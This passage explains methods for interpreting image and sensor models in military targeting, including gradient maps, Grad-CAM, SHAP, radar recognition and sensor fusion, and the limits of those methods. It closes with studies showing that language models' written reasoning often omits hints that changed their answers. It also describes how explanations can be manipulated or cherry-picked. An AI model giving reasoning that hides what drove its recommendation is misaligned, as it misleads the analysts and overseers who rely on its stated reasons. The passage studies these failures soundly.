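A developer who has the weights can use a faster method. The calculation that adjusts the weights in training can also, with the weights held fixed, show how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for "missile launcher". A gradient map shows the size of this effect, called the gradient, at every pixel, usually as a scatter of bright dots. The map helps find where a model is fragile, because adversarial attacks exploit the same gradients.

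The gradient has a serious flaw as an explanation of the score, because it can be zero for an input that raised the score. Suppose the score equals a heat reading up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher reading. At a reading of 2, a tiny change in the reading doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would have been 0 without any heat.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline that stands for the absence of information, commonly an all-black picture. The program fades the real picture in from the baseline in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step and averages the results. For pixel i,

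IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the picture, x′ the baseline, F the network's score for the class, and α the degree of fading, from 0 (baseline) to 1 (full picture). In the heat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives 1, which is the whole score. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

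The contributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the picture's score minus the baseline's. A developer can therefore total the contributions of the pixels on the bus and of those around it, and calculate what share of this difference in the "missile launcher" score came from each group. Sundararajan and colleagues also used contributions to find a design fault in a network that predicted the effects of chemicals. Several atoms in one molecule had identical contributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the designers had not fully connected the network's information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

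If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, the first bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the pixel's contribution. A black baseline therefore gives every black pixel a contribution of zero. That may be harmless in a daylight photograph, but in a radar image the dark shadow behind a vehicle carries information about its shape, and the map would leave it out.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies gradients to the grids from the last of the network's pattern-detecting layers instead of to the pixels. The program first gives each grid k a weight, the average effect of its cells on the class score y. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

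weightₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map(cell) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ(cell))

For example, one grid might respond to long flat surfaces and have a weight of 2 for "missile launcher", while another responds to rows of windows and has a weight of −1. A cell on the roof of the bus, with values of 0.9 and 0.1 in the two grids, scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7. A cell on the side of the bus, with values of 0.2 and 0.8, scores −0.4, which the program sets to zero. The program then stretches the map of scores over the photograph, and the user sees the roof highlighted.

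To investigate misclassified photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues made one map for the wrong label and another for the right one. Some errors that had looked absurd became understandable. When they altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned more than 99.99% probability to "airliner", the maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the correct animals. For the bus, a developer could request the map for "bus", a label that scored only 0.04. If that map highlights the vehicle, the network probably detected features of a bus but gave them too little weight. If the map is blank or scattered, the network may not have detected those features, which would call for different training pictures.

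The method has also led to a successful repair. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network got 82% right on a test with a more even gender balance. The maps showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

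Grad-CAM has two weaknesses on overhead images. First, its map is coarse, typically 14 × 14 cells. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, that is a square almost five metres across, large enough to contain a car. Second, the averaging step merges separate objects, because each grid gets a single weight and the object with the strongest gradient dominates it. Klotz and colleagues describe a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM marked only one. A developer who relied on that map might conclude that the network had ignored the other four.

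Other studies have found heat maps of satellite images hard to read even when they work as designed. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) examined models that connect satellite images with places. The maps highlighted rivers and the edges of water in rainforest, but were much harder to interpret over desert. In cities they tended to follow roads and waterways, and patterns emerged only after the researchers cropped the bright regions and grouped similar ones. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used Grad-CAM on a network that separates real satellite images from AI-generated ones, a task that armed forces may increasingly face. The maps highlighted local details but showed little about the image as a whole, so they might not reveal inconsistencies such as shadows that point in different directions in different parts of a fake.

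### Dividing the score among the inputs

Covering one part at a time can mislead when parts substitute for each other. If either the flat roof or a pipe lying on it is enough to keep the score high, covering only one changes little, and both look unimportant. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by testing each input together with every possible combination of the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used way of applying them to any model. The contribution of input i is

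φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of inputs, T stands for each set of inputs that leaves out i, |T| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(T) is the score when the system has only those inputs. The second bracket is the amount by which adding i raises the score. The first bracket weights these amounts so that φᵢ is the average over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

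Take an invented decision-support system that scores a building as a "military site" from its shape (S), its heat (H) and its label in a database (D). A developer runs it with every combination:

| Inputs available | "Military site" score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| S | 0.30 |
| H | 0.20 |
| D | 0.60 |
| S and H | 0.45 |
| S and D | 0.80 |
| H and D | 0.70 |
| S, H and D | 0.95 |

There are six orders in which the three inputs could arrive. In each, an input gets credit for the rise at the moment it joins:

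| Order | S adds | H adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| S, D, H | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| H, S, D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| H, D, S | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D, S, H | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| D, H, S | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The averages add up to 0.85, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.95. The database label contributed the most, more than half of the total. The developer can also see that the label adds 0.50 regardless of the sensor readings, while shape and heat together add slightly more than the sum of what each adds alone.

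None of this can show that the label was out of date. The system receives the word "military" from the database whether the building is still a barracks or became a school after the army moved out years ago, so every number in both tables is the same in either case. To find the error, somebody has to look outside the model and check when the database entry was last correct.

The numbers also depend on what "without the label" means. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the scores. A developer who draws those cases from a garrison town will start from a higher score than 0.10, and the label will appear to have contributed less. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once that choice is made, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution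 never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

Integrated gradients add up correctly too, but they can disagree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients credit the first input with the entire score, because it alone limits the score. Shapley values credit each input with half, because the score would be zero if either input were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. A developer examining a system that fuses two sensors could reasonably want both answers, since integrated gradients show which sensor held the score down and Shapley values show that the system needed both sensors.

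Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the system on every combination of inputs, which takes 8 runs for three inputs, over a million for 20, and far more for the pixels of an image. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations, or treat whole regions of the image as single inputs.

### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For a photograph, finding that change takes almost the same search that Szegedy and colleagues used to make a neural network classify a school bus as an ostrich, and the result is usually a change that people can't see. It is a correct answer and may interest a developer who is testing for weaknesses, but a list of slight changes to 50,000 pixels explains nothing to anyone else. Useful counterfactuals for images are limited to changes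 that a person could describe, such as removing the pipe or replacing the car park with grass.

Databases and sensor readings are easier to explain, because each input already has a name. Suppose the system in the example flags every building that scores above 0.75. The score is 0.45 without the label, 0.70 without the shape, and 0.80 without the heat. Removing either the label or the shape would have prevented the flag, even though the label's Shapley value is more than twice as large. Shapley values don't show this because they only divide up the score. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision, and one such as "The system would not have flagged this building without its database label" also gives an operator one specific thing to check.

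Martens, Shmueli and colleagues make a similar comparison for loans in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). A rejected applicant could receive a list of the 100 most important factors, or learn that $200 more income would have been enough. They warn that several counterfactuals can be true at once, and that whoever chooses which one to report can mislead. A bank might tell an applicant about income and leave out that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. In the building example, an official who wanted to protect the database's managers could report only the counterfactual about shape. Martens and colleagues also note that a counterfactual can reveal a secret threshold. For a targeting system, that would help an enemy work out how much camouflage is enough.

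Attribution methods can produce something close to a counterfactual. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM, so that the map highlights regions that lower the score for a class. On the bus, the windows might lower the score for "launcher". *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to sort factors into those that work for a classification and those that work against it. Developers often ask why the model chose "launcher" over "bus", and this sorting helps answer that.

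### Radar images of military vehicles

Much of the published work on military objects concerns synthetic aperture radar. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes how the radar sends out signals from different angles and a computer calculates an image from the strength and timing of the echoes. The vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by speckled ground called clutter. Heat maps of single pixels are hard to interpret in such images, so researchers often score whole regions.

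*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* calculated Shapley values for the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter in eight networks trained on the MSTAR collection. The researchers replaced missing regions with faint noise instead of black, because the shadow is already dark. Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, and the network with the 50% share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%. Shaya's experiments with blanked-out vehicles measured how much information the background contains, but not how much trained networks use it when the vehicle is in full view, which the Shapley values do measure.

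For four vehicle types, the vehicle made a negative contribution in one of the networks, so replacing it with noise would have raised the score for the correct class. The researchers suspected that the network was using the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, which differed between types in similar ways in the training and test images. When they evened out these differences, the contribution of clutter fell, but large networks still relied on the texture of the ground. A developer who sees a high clutter share after a misidentification can therefore test two possible causes, the vehicle's relative brightness and the ground's texture.

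Shaya cites an earlier study in which Grad-CAM maps also showed a network relying on clutter, in this case for six of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, where its accuracy was 97.6%. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it identified 79.2% of the MSTAR images, about six percentage points more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, although one might expect radar pretraining to make a network concentrate more on vehicles.

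Developers can use the same scores to check a repair. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a recogniser designed to suppress clutter. Its designers compared SHAP values for the vehicle, shadow and clutter with those of existing methods, and found that clutter had less influence on the new model across several backgrounds. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, instead build the explanation into the recogniser. Its output is a sum of physical components of the radar echo, each multiplied by a weight:

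prediction = r₁λ₁ + r₂λ₂ + …

where each r is a component and each λ its weight. An analyst who knows how a vehicle reflects radar could judge whether the heaviest components make sense, and there is no need for a second program to estimate them afterwards. Wang and colleagues report accurate recognition on four datasets.

Some causes of error do not show up in any of these scores. Shaya trained networks on images taken from certain angles above the horizon and tested them on images taken from others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. In another test, the training set included images from the test angle for most vehicle types, but for a few types the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away. The network recognised only 9.0% of the images of those few types, and mistook most of the rest for types it had been trained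 on at the test angle. A heat map of such an error might fall squarely on the vehicle and look reasonable, but it would not show that the network had no training images of that vehicle from that angle.

### Errors in fused sensors

When a system combines sensors, it can be hard to tell which one caused a wrong identification. A fusion network mixes their signals in its early layers, so when it draws a box around an object, there is no separate camera or radar score to inspect.

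*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for separating each sensor's contribution in an already trained network. The method tracks which part of each layer's values came from which sensor, all the way to the output. The user can then see how much of a detection came from the camera, the radar and the lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light). *ReSPEC* (2026) describes a simpler method for a detector with colour, infrared, radar and depth sensors. It uses gradients to calculate a contribution score for each sensor, as part of a system that reconfigures the sensors while it runs.

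A large contribution from one sensor isn't necessarily suspicious. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a car's camera and lidar disagreed. It calculated Shapley values separately for different distances because an overall average hid the differences. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Detections by the camera alone were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range at which designers usually rely on lidar. Detection depended more on lidar for objects behind the car than for those in front.

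Park's and Cao's groups both used road-driving data, so their percentages may not hold for a drone, but the approach still applies. If an infrared sensor supplied 80% of the score for the bus, a developer would want to know the usual figure for vehicles at that distance. If it is 75%, the infrared share doesn't explain much, but if it is 20%, the developer could look for a hot engine, a faulty sensor or a camera view blocked by smoke.

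### Explanations in layers

A developer may want all of these numbers, but a commander making a decision probably doesn't. Preece and Cerutti, with colleagues at IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory, propose packing several explanations of one output into a single file, from which each user takes what they need (*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, 2019). They distinguish six kinds of recipient: those who build a system, those who run it, those who use its output to make decisions, those whom the decisions affect, those whose data trained the system, and those who examine it, such as auditors.

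The file has three layers. The first, traceability, links the output to what happened inside the model, for example through a map of the parts of a video that influenced the output. The second, justification, connects those parts to the conclusion in terms people understand. The third, assurance, relates the conclusion to policy and shows that the system evaluated alternatives. Each layer refers to the one before it, so that the readable explanation isn't just made up afterwards. For the building in the Shapley example, the first layer could hold the eight scores and the database record. The second could record that the label contributed more to the identification than the shape and heat combined, and the third could list "school" among the alternatives and include the rule for checking protected sites.

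Preece and Cerutti illustrate the idea with cameras in a public marketplace. Software detects a sudden burst of apparently violent movement and retrieves sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting. Together, the movement and chanting suggest a harmless local dance. The first layer would mark the movements and sounds that mattered, and the third would show that the system had compared aggression with a harmless explanation. The example is a proposal and doesn't test whether layered explanations improve decisions. It also depends on a person, because in Preece and Cerutti's version the software shows the movement and chanting to an experienced analyst, who recognises the dance from knowledge of the region that the system doesn't have.

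## Can such explanations be trusted when the model is wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog next to two heat maps, one marking the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. A heat map shows which parts of a picture affected the network's score, but not what the network detected there. If a map for "missile launcher" highlights the roof of a bus, the network may have matched the roof to a launch tube, a loading ramp or any long flat surface.

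Rudin thinks this happens often, because many maps mainly trace edges, and a picture's edges are the same for every label. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct label. Readers never see the map for a wrong label, such as the flute, and the map they do see would look just as convincing if the model were always wrong.

Some methods are less prone to this than others. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) compared maps for two different labels on the same picture. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed with the label. Plain gradient maps changed much more, as did maps from the paper's own method, which marked the dog in a picture but not the cat when the label was "dog". A developer can check for the problem by requesting the map for an obviously absurd label, though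 even a map that changes with the label shows only a location.

### Does the map depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. That network could only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

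Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any model or training data. Such a map would outline the bus neatly whatever the network had learned. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An analyst judging by eye could therefore accept a map from a network whose layers had been randomised.

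The tests also have weaknesses. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure random noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the map before it. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation of the later layers, because if the early layers ignore the lake behind an angler, random weights in the later layers cannot make the network respond to it. When they checked whether blurring the highlighted areas lowered the model's score, guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this.

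Developers of new methods now commonly run the randomisation test, with varying results. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to maps for a weather model, and every method passed. But in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a new method ranked a picture's pixels in almost exactly the same order after the researchers randomised the network's last three layers. The rank correlation was about 1.00, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Binder's argument may explain part of this, since the earlier layers were intact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both tests and still be useless for the task.

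### Does removing the highlighted parts change the output?

A more direct test of faithfulness is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes faster than with random deletion. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied this test to 30 series of sales figures. Deleting points in order of attributed importance changed the forecast much faster than random deletion, and putting the points back in that order restored the forecast faster. So attributions can contain real information about a model.

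Images are harder to test because any patch that is removed has to be filled with something. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They made explanation maps using patches of three sizes, either square or fitted to the outlines in the image, and five kinds of filling. These choices changed the maps, sometimes so much that maps of the same output contradicted each other. One common filling is the darkest value in the image, but water also looks dark in radar images, so a patch meant to remove evidence could look like water.

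The same difficulty affected the test meant to show which maps were faithful. When Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions by adding random noise, the network classified those regions as water whatever they had been. They solved this by filling water with the average value of dry land and dry land with the average value of water. That works with two classes, but with ten types of vehicle there is no obvious opposite to fill in. Klotz and colleagues similarly concluded that tests of faithfulness on overhead photographs share the flaws of the covering methods they are meant to judge.

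Researchers can avoid the problem by building a model whose reasons they already know. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes 100 networks, each trained on pictures of two similar species with completely random labels. The researchers then altered part of every picture in one class. Seventy per cent of the networks classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly, which was possible only by using the alteration. A faithful heat map should therefore put nearly all the importance there. The maps' success depended on the method and the type of alteration. They could also mislead about the other class, which the networks recognised by the absence of the alteration. This limitation matters for military errors such as the Patriot battery's shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003. One cause was that the battery did not receive a friend-or-foe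 signal, and a heat map has no good way to mark a missing signal.

### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, probably in part because both hide the same patches of the picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001. When asked how they would resolve such conflicts, most practitioners either named an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know.

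Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different effects and can both be right. Disagreement becomes a problem when a user has one question, such as whether the roof caused the label, and treats both maps as answers to it. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are correct either, because models can be trained to make different explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes.

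### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Some of these limits will remain even with better software. In an invented model, the "launcher" score depends only on a heat reading. The score is 0.2 at a reading of 0, rises to 0.9 at 1 and falls back to 0.2 at 2. For a vehicle with a reading of 2 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give heat a contribution of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. They also give heat a contribution of 0 in a second model that ignores heat and always returns 0.2. The attributions therefore can't distinguish the two models, although cooling the vehicle slightly would raise the first model's score and leave the second's unchanged.

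Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their result covers every method that is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the score minus the baseline score, and linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution is the same as if one explained its function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both. For any contribution and any behaviour near the actual input, some model has both. A user who looks only at the contributions and tries to work out whether the model responds to a small change in an input therefore faces the limit

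specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the worst-case chance, across models, of correctly concluding that a model responds, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly concluding that it doesn't. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is as good as the limit allows.

Real training may never produce models as awkward as those in this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. However, the image test concerned single pixels, and whether the output changes when a developer covers a whole roof is an easier question.

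They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the bus, a developer could replace the roof with a hundred other plausible roofs and count how often the score stays above the threshold of 0.8. This test answers one narrow question, but it measures what the model does instead of inferring it from a map.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose infrared and radar both indicate a vehicle's size. One trained copy of a model may rely more on infrared, and another, equally accurate, more on radar. A ranking of the inputs by importance that is faithful to each copy must change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking must be wrong about one of the copies unless it declares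 a tie, which makes it incomplete. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging over at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left some inputs tied.

The survey did not cover military sensors, but these often measure the same object, so the problem probably applies to them. It matters less to someone explaining a single error, who only needs to know what that copy of the model relied on. If the developer has retrained the model since the error, the problem matters a good deal, because the sensors may rank differently in the new copy even if its accuracy is unchanged.

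### Manipulated explanations

Attribution methods examine how a model behaves on inputs other than the real one, such as masked copies, a baseline or slight variations. Someone can therefore adjust the input or the model to change the explanation while the output stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) deliberately produces a false explanation using a hand-drawn cat. It notes that anyone looking at that explanation would spot the trick. People most need explanations when they can't easily judge them by eye, and the paper notes that the trick would be much harder to spot in those cases.

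An enemy who has disguised a decoy as a launcher would want the heat map to centre on the decoy, because a map centred on the gravel beside it might make an operator suspicious. A supplier might want a model that relies on the background to look as if it relies on the vehicle, at least until the customer has accepted it. The supplier could do this without tampering, by presenting the most flattering map from several methods, patch sizes and fillings. Martens and colleagues call such explanations cherry-picked. They also point out that different inputs can appear important when a program estimates SHAP values twice with different random numbers, so a supplier could repeat the calculation until it liked the result.

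A customer can make this harder by fixing the method and its settings before seeing any maps, and by having its own testers run the method. Replacing the background and measuring the score adds a further safeguard that doesn't depend on a map.

### Explanations of right and wrong outputs

Few of these tests address whether explanations are worse for wrong outputs than for right ones, a question that matters most after a misidentification. According to *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), studies of highlighted text usually included only correct outputs because the explanation methods tended to do badly on errors.

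The most direct comparison comes from record matching, the task of deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) measured the faithfulness of explanations separately for language models' correct and incorrect answers. Faithfulness was nearly the same for both when the explanations came from methods that, like LIME and SHAP, explain the model from outside. One model's explanations of its own answers were much less faithful when those answers were wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found lower faithfulness for wrong answers on some measures.

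That is encouraging for attribution methods, but the evidence is limited. Record matching is closer to the database side of a decision-support system than to interpreting drone images. There seems to be no comparable measurement for photographs, radar or fused sensors. *PhaseWin* (2026) includes maps for misclassified and missed objects, but only as illustrations.

An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. In the 2024 crowdsourcing study, 400 workers repeated the experiments with texts that the model had misclassified, 100 from each dataset. The study concluded that the highlighted words helped to expose the errors, though showing more of them didn't always help. Even when the words were chosen at random, results were worse than for correctly classified texts, which suggests that the misclassified texts were more ambiguous to begin with.

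Explanations probably help less with images. If a network mistook the bus for a launcher because of faint patterns that people can't see, a faithful map may highlight areas where a person sees nothing unusual, leaving the error unexplained. If the map highlights the vehicle, an operator may take that as confirmation of the label, which does little harm when the label is correct but makes an error more convincing.

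### Models that people can read directly

Rudin proposes building interpretable models, whose calculations people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that reproduced the model completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% to distrust. This argument is convincing for methods that imitate a model, as LIME does. It is too strong for a single measurement such as "covering the roof lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.30", which is true though incomplete.

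For images, Rudin's example is a prototype network. During training it picks out parts of training pictures that are typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It then compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × similarity₁ + weight₂ × similarity₂ + …

The user sees each part beside the prototype it matched. For the bus, the display might pair the roof with a launch tube from a training picture. This would show what the network took the roof to be, the kind of information the husky map lacks. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones researchers had built them from.

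But a neural network still computes the similarity. The display shows that the network matched the roof to the tube, but not whether it did so because of shape, shading or a pattern that people can't see. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) warns that people can't always make sense of the individual pieces of such explanations. Radar may be more promising, since Wang and colleagues built a recogniser from physical components of the echo that a specialist can interpret.

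Rudin's case is strongest for data that already consist of named quantities. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

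The last step of a fused targeting system could also be a points system. It might give a building three points for a "military" database entry, two for its shape and one for its heat, and flag anything with five or more. Everyone could then see that an old entry counts as much as a new one. Rudin similarly points out that judges may not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. The points system would still flag a school with an outdated entry, but its users would be more likely to know what to check.

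This works only if the sensors' results remain separate until the end, which rules out fusion networks that mix the signals early. The two points for shape would normally come from an image network, so that part would be as opaque as before. Readable models also don't necessarily help people find errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

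### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Rudin rejects as a myth the belief, common among developers, that a more explainable model must be less accurate. When the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it included a chart of this trade-off, but Rudin points out that the chart had no units and no data behind it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

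Rudin also argues from theory that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large set of good models probably includes one that people can understand. Caraker and colleagues start from the same fact but conclude that rankings are unstable because equally good models rely on different inputs. Both can be right, because having many good models gives a developer more choice when selecting one but makes an explanation of the selected model less general.

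Images remain the difficult case. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images and claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Wood expects armed forces to keep weighing speed and precision against soldiers' need to understand their systems, and sees pressure towards systems that are more sophisticated and possibly less transparent. Wood adds that explainability can itself create risk if it leads users to think a system is unlikely to make mistakes.

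Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An armed force could require this of its suppliers. Suppose the opaque detector wrongly flags 1% of 9,990 harmless vehicles, an interpretable one wrongly flags 1.5%, and both find the same number of launchers. The opaque detector then produces about 100 wrong flags and the interpretable one about 150, so the interpretable detector leads to fewer mistaken strikes only if its users catch over 50 more errors than the opaque detector's users do.

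## Can a language model explain its own recommendation?

A heat map can mark the roof of a bus, but it can't show what the network identified the roof as. Language models appear to fill this gap because they give reasons in sentences. Armed forces already use these models to summarise intelligence and, as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, to flag potential targets.

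A language model calculates a score for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It adds one of the likely ones and repeats the calculation with the longer text. It produces both its recommendations and the reasons it gives for them this way, so a stated reason can misdescribe how the model reached its recommendation.

In an invented case, an analyst gives a model a folder of reports and asks which sites an enemy brigade is using. The model recommends a walled compound beside a canal as an ammunition depot, and cites three reports. A drone crew saw lorries arriving there at night. In an intercepted call, an officer mentioned a delivery to "the store by the canal". A database of military facilities lists the compound as an ammunition depot. If all three reports were right, the compound would very probably be a depot. But nobody has checked the database entry for six years,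 and an aid organisation now stores food in the compound.

The analyst can get three kinds of account of this recommendation. The model may write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. The analyst can ask for a justification afterwards. The answer can also cite the reports.

### Reasoning written before an answer

Written reasoning can influence an answer, because the model calculates each new word from all the text so far. But other parts of the prompt influence the answer too, and the reasoning may leave them out. To find out how often this happens, researchers plant hints. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. They then take the cases in which the hint changed the answer and calculate

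mention rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on two leading models of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

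Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that pointed to an earlier answer. These figures are approximate because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

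Operators may see less than this, since a product can display the answer without the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
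| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest mention rate in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. The keyword search may exaggerate the gap, because the reasoning is much longer than the answer and so more likely to contain words such as "pattern" or "source" by chance.

Suppose the folder on the compound also held an email from a senior officer who was sure the compound was the depot. That email could sway the recommendation without appearing in the brief the operator reads. An auditor with the full reasoning would be more likely to notice the email's influence, but might still miss it.

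Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. According to Young, Baker and colleagues hold that reasoning can be very informative for people monitoring a model even if it doesn't mirror the computation. That is a fair point about monitoring for dangerous behaviour. Such reasoning is less useful to an analyst who needs to know which report the recommendation depended on, because it may omit that report.

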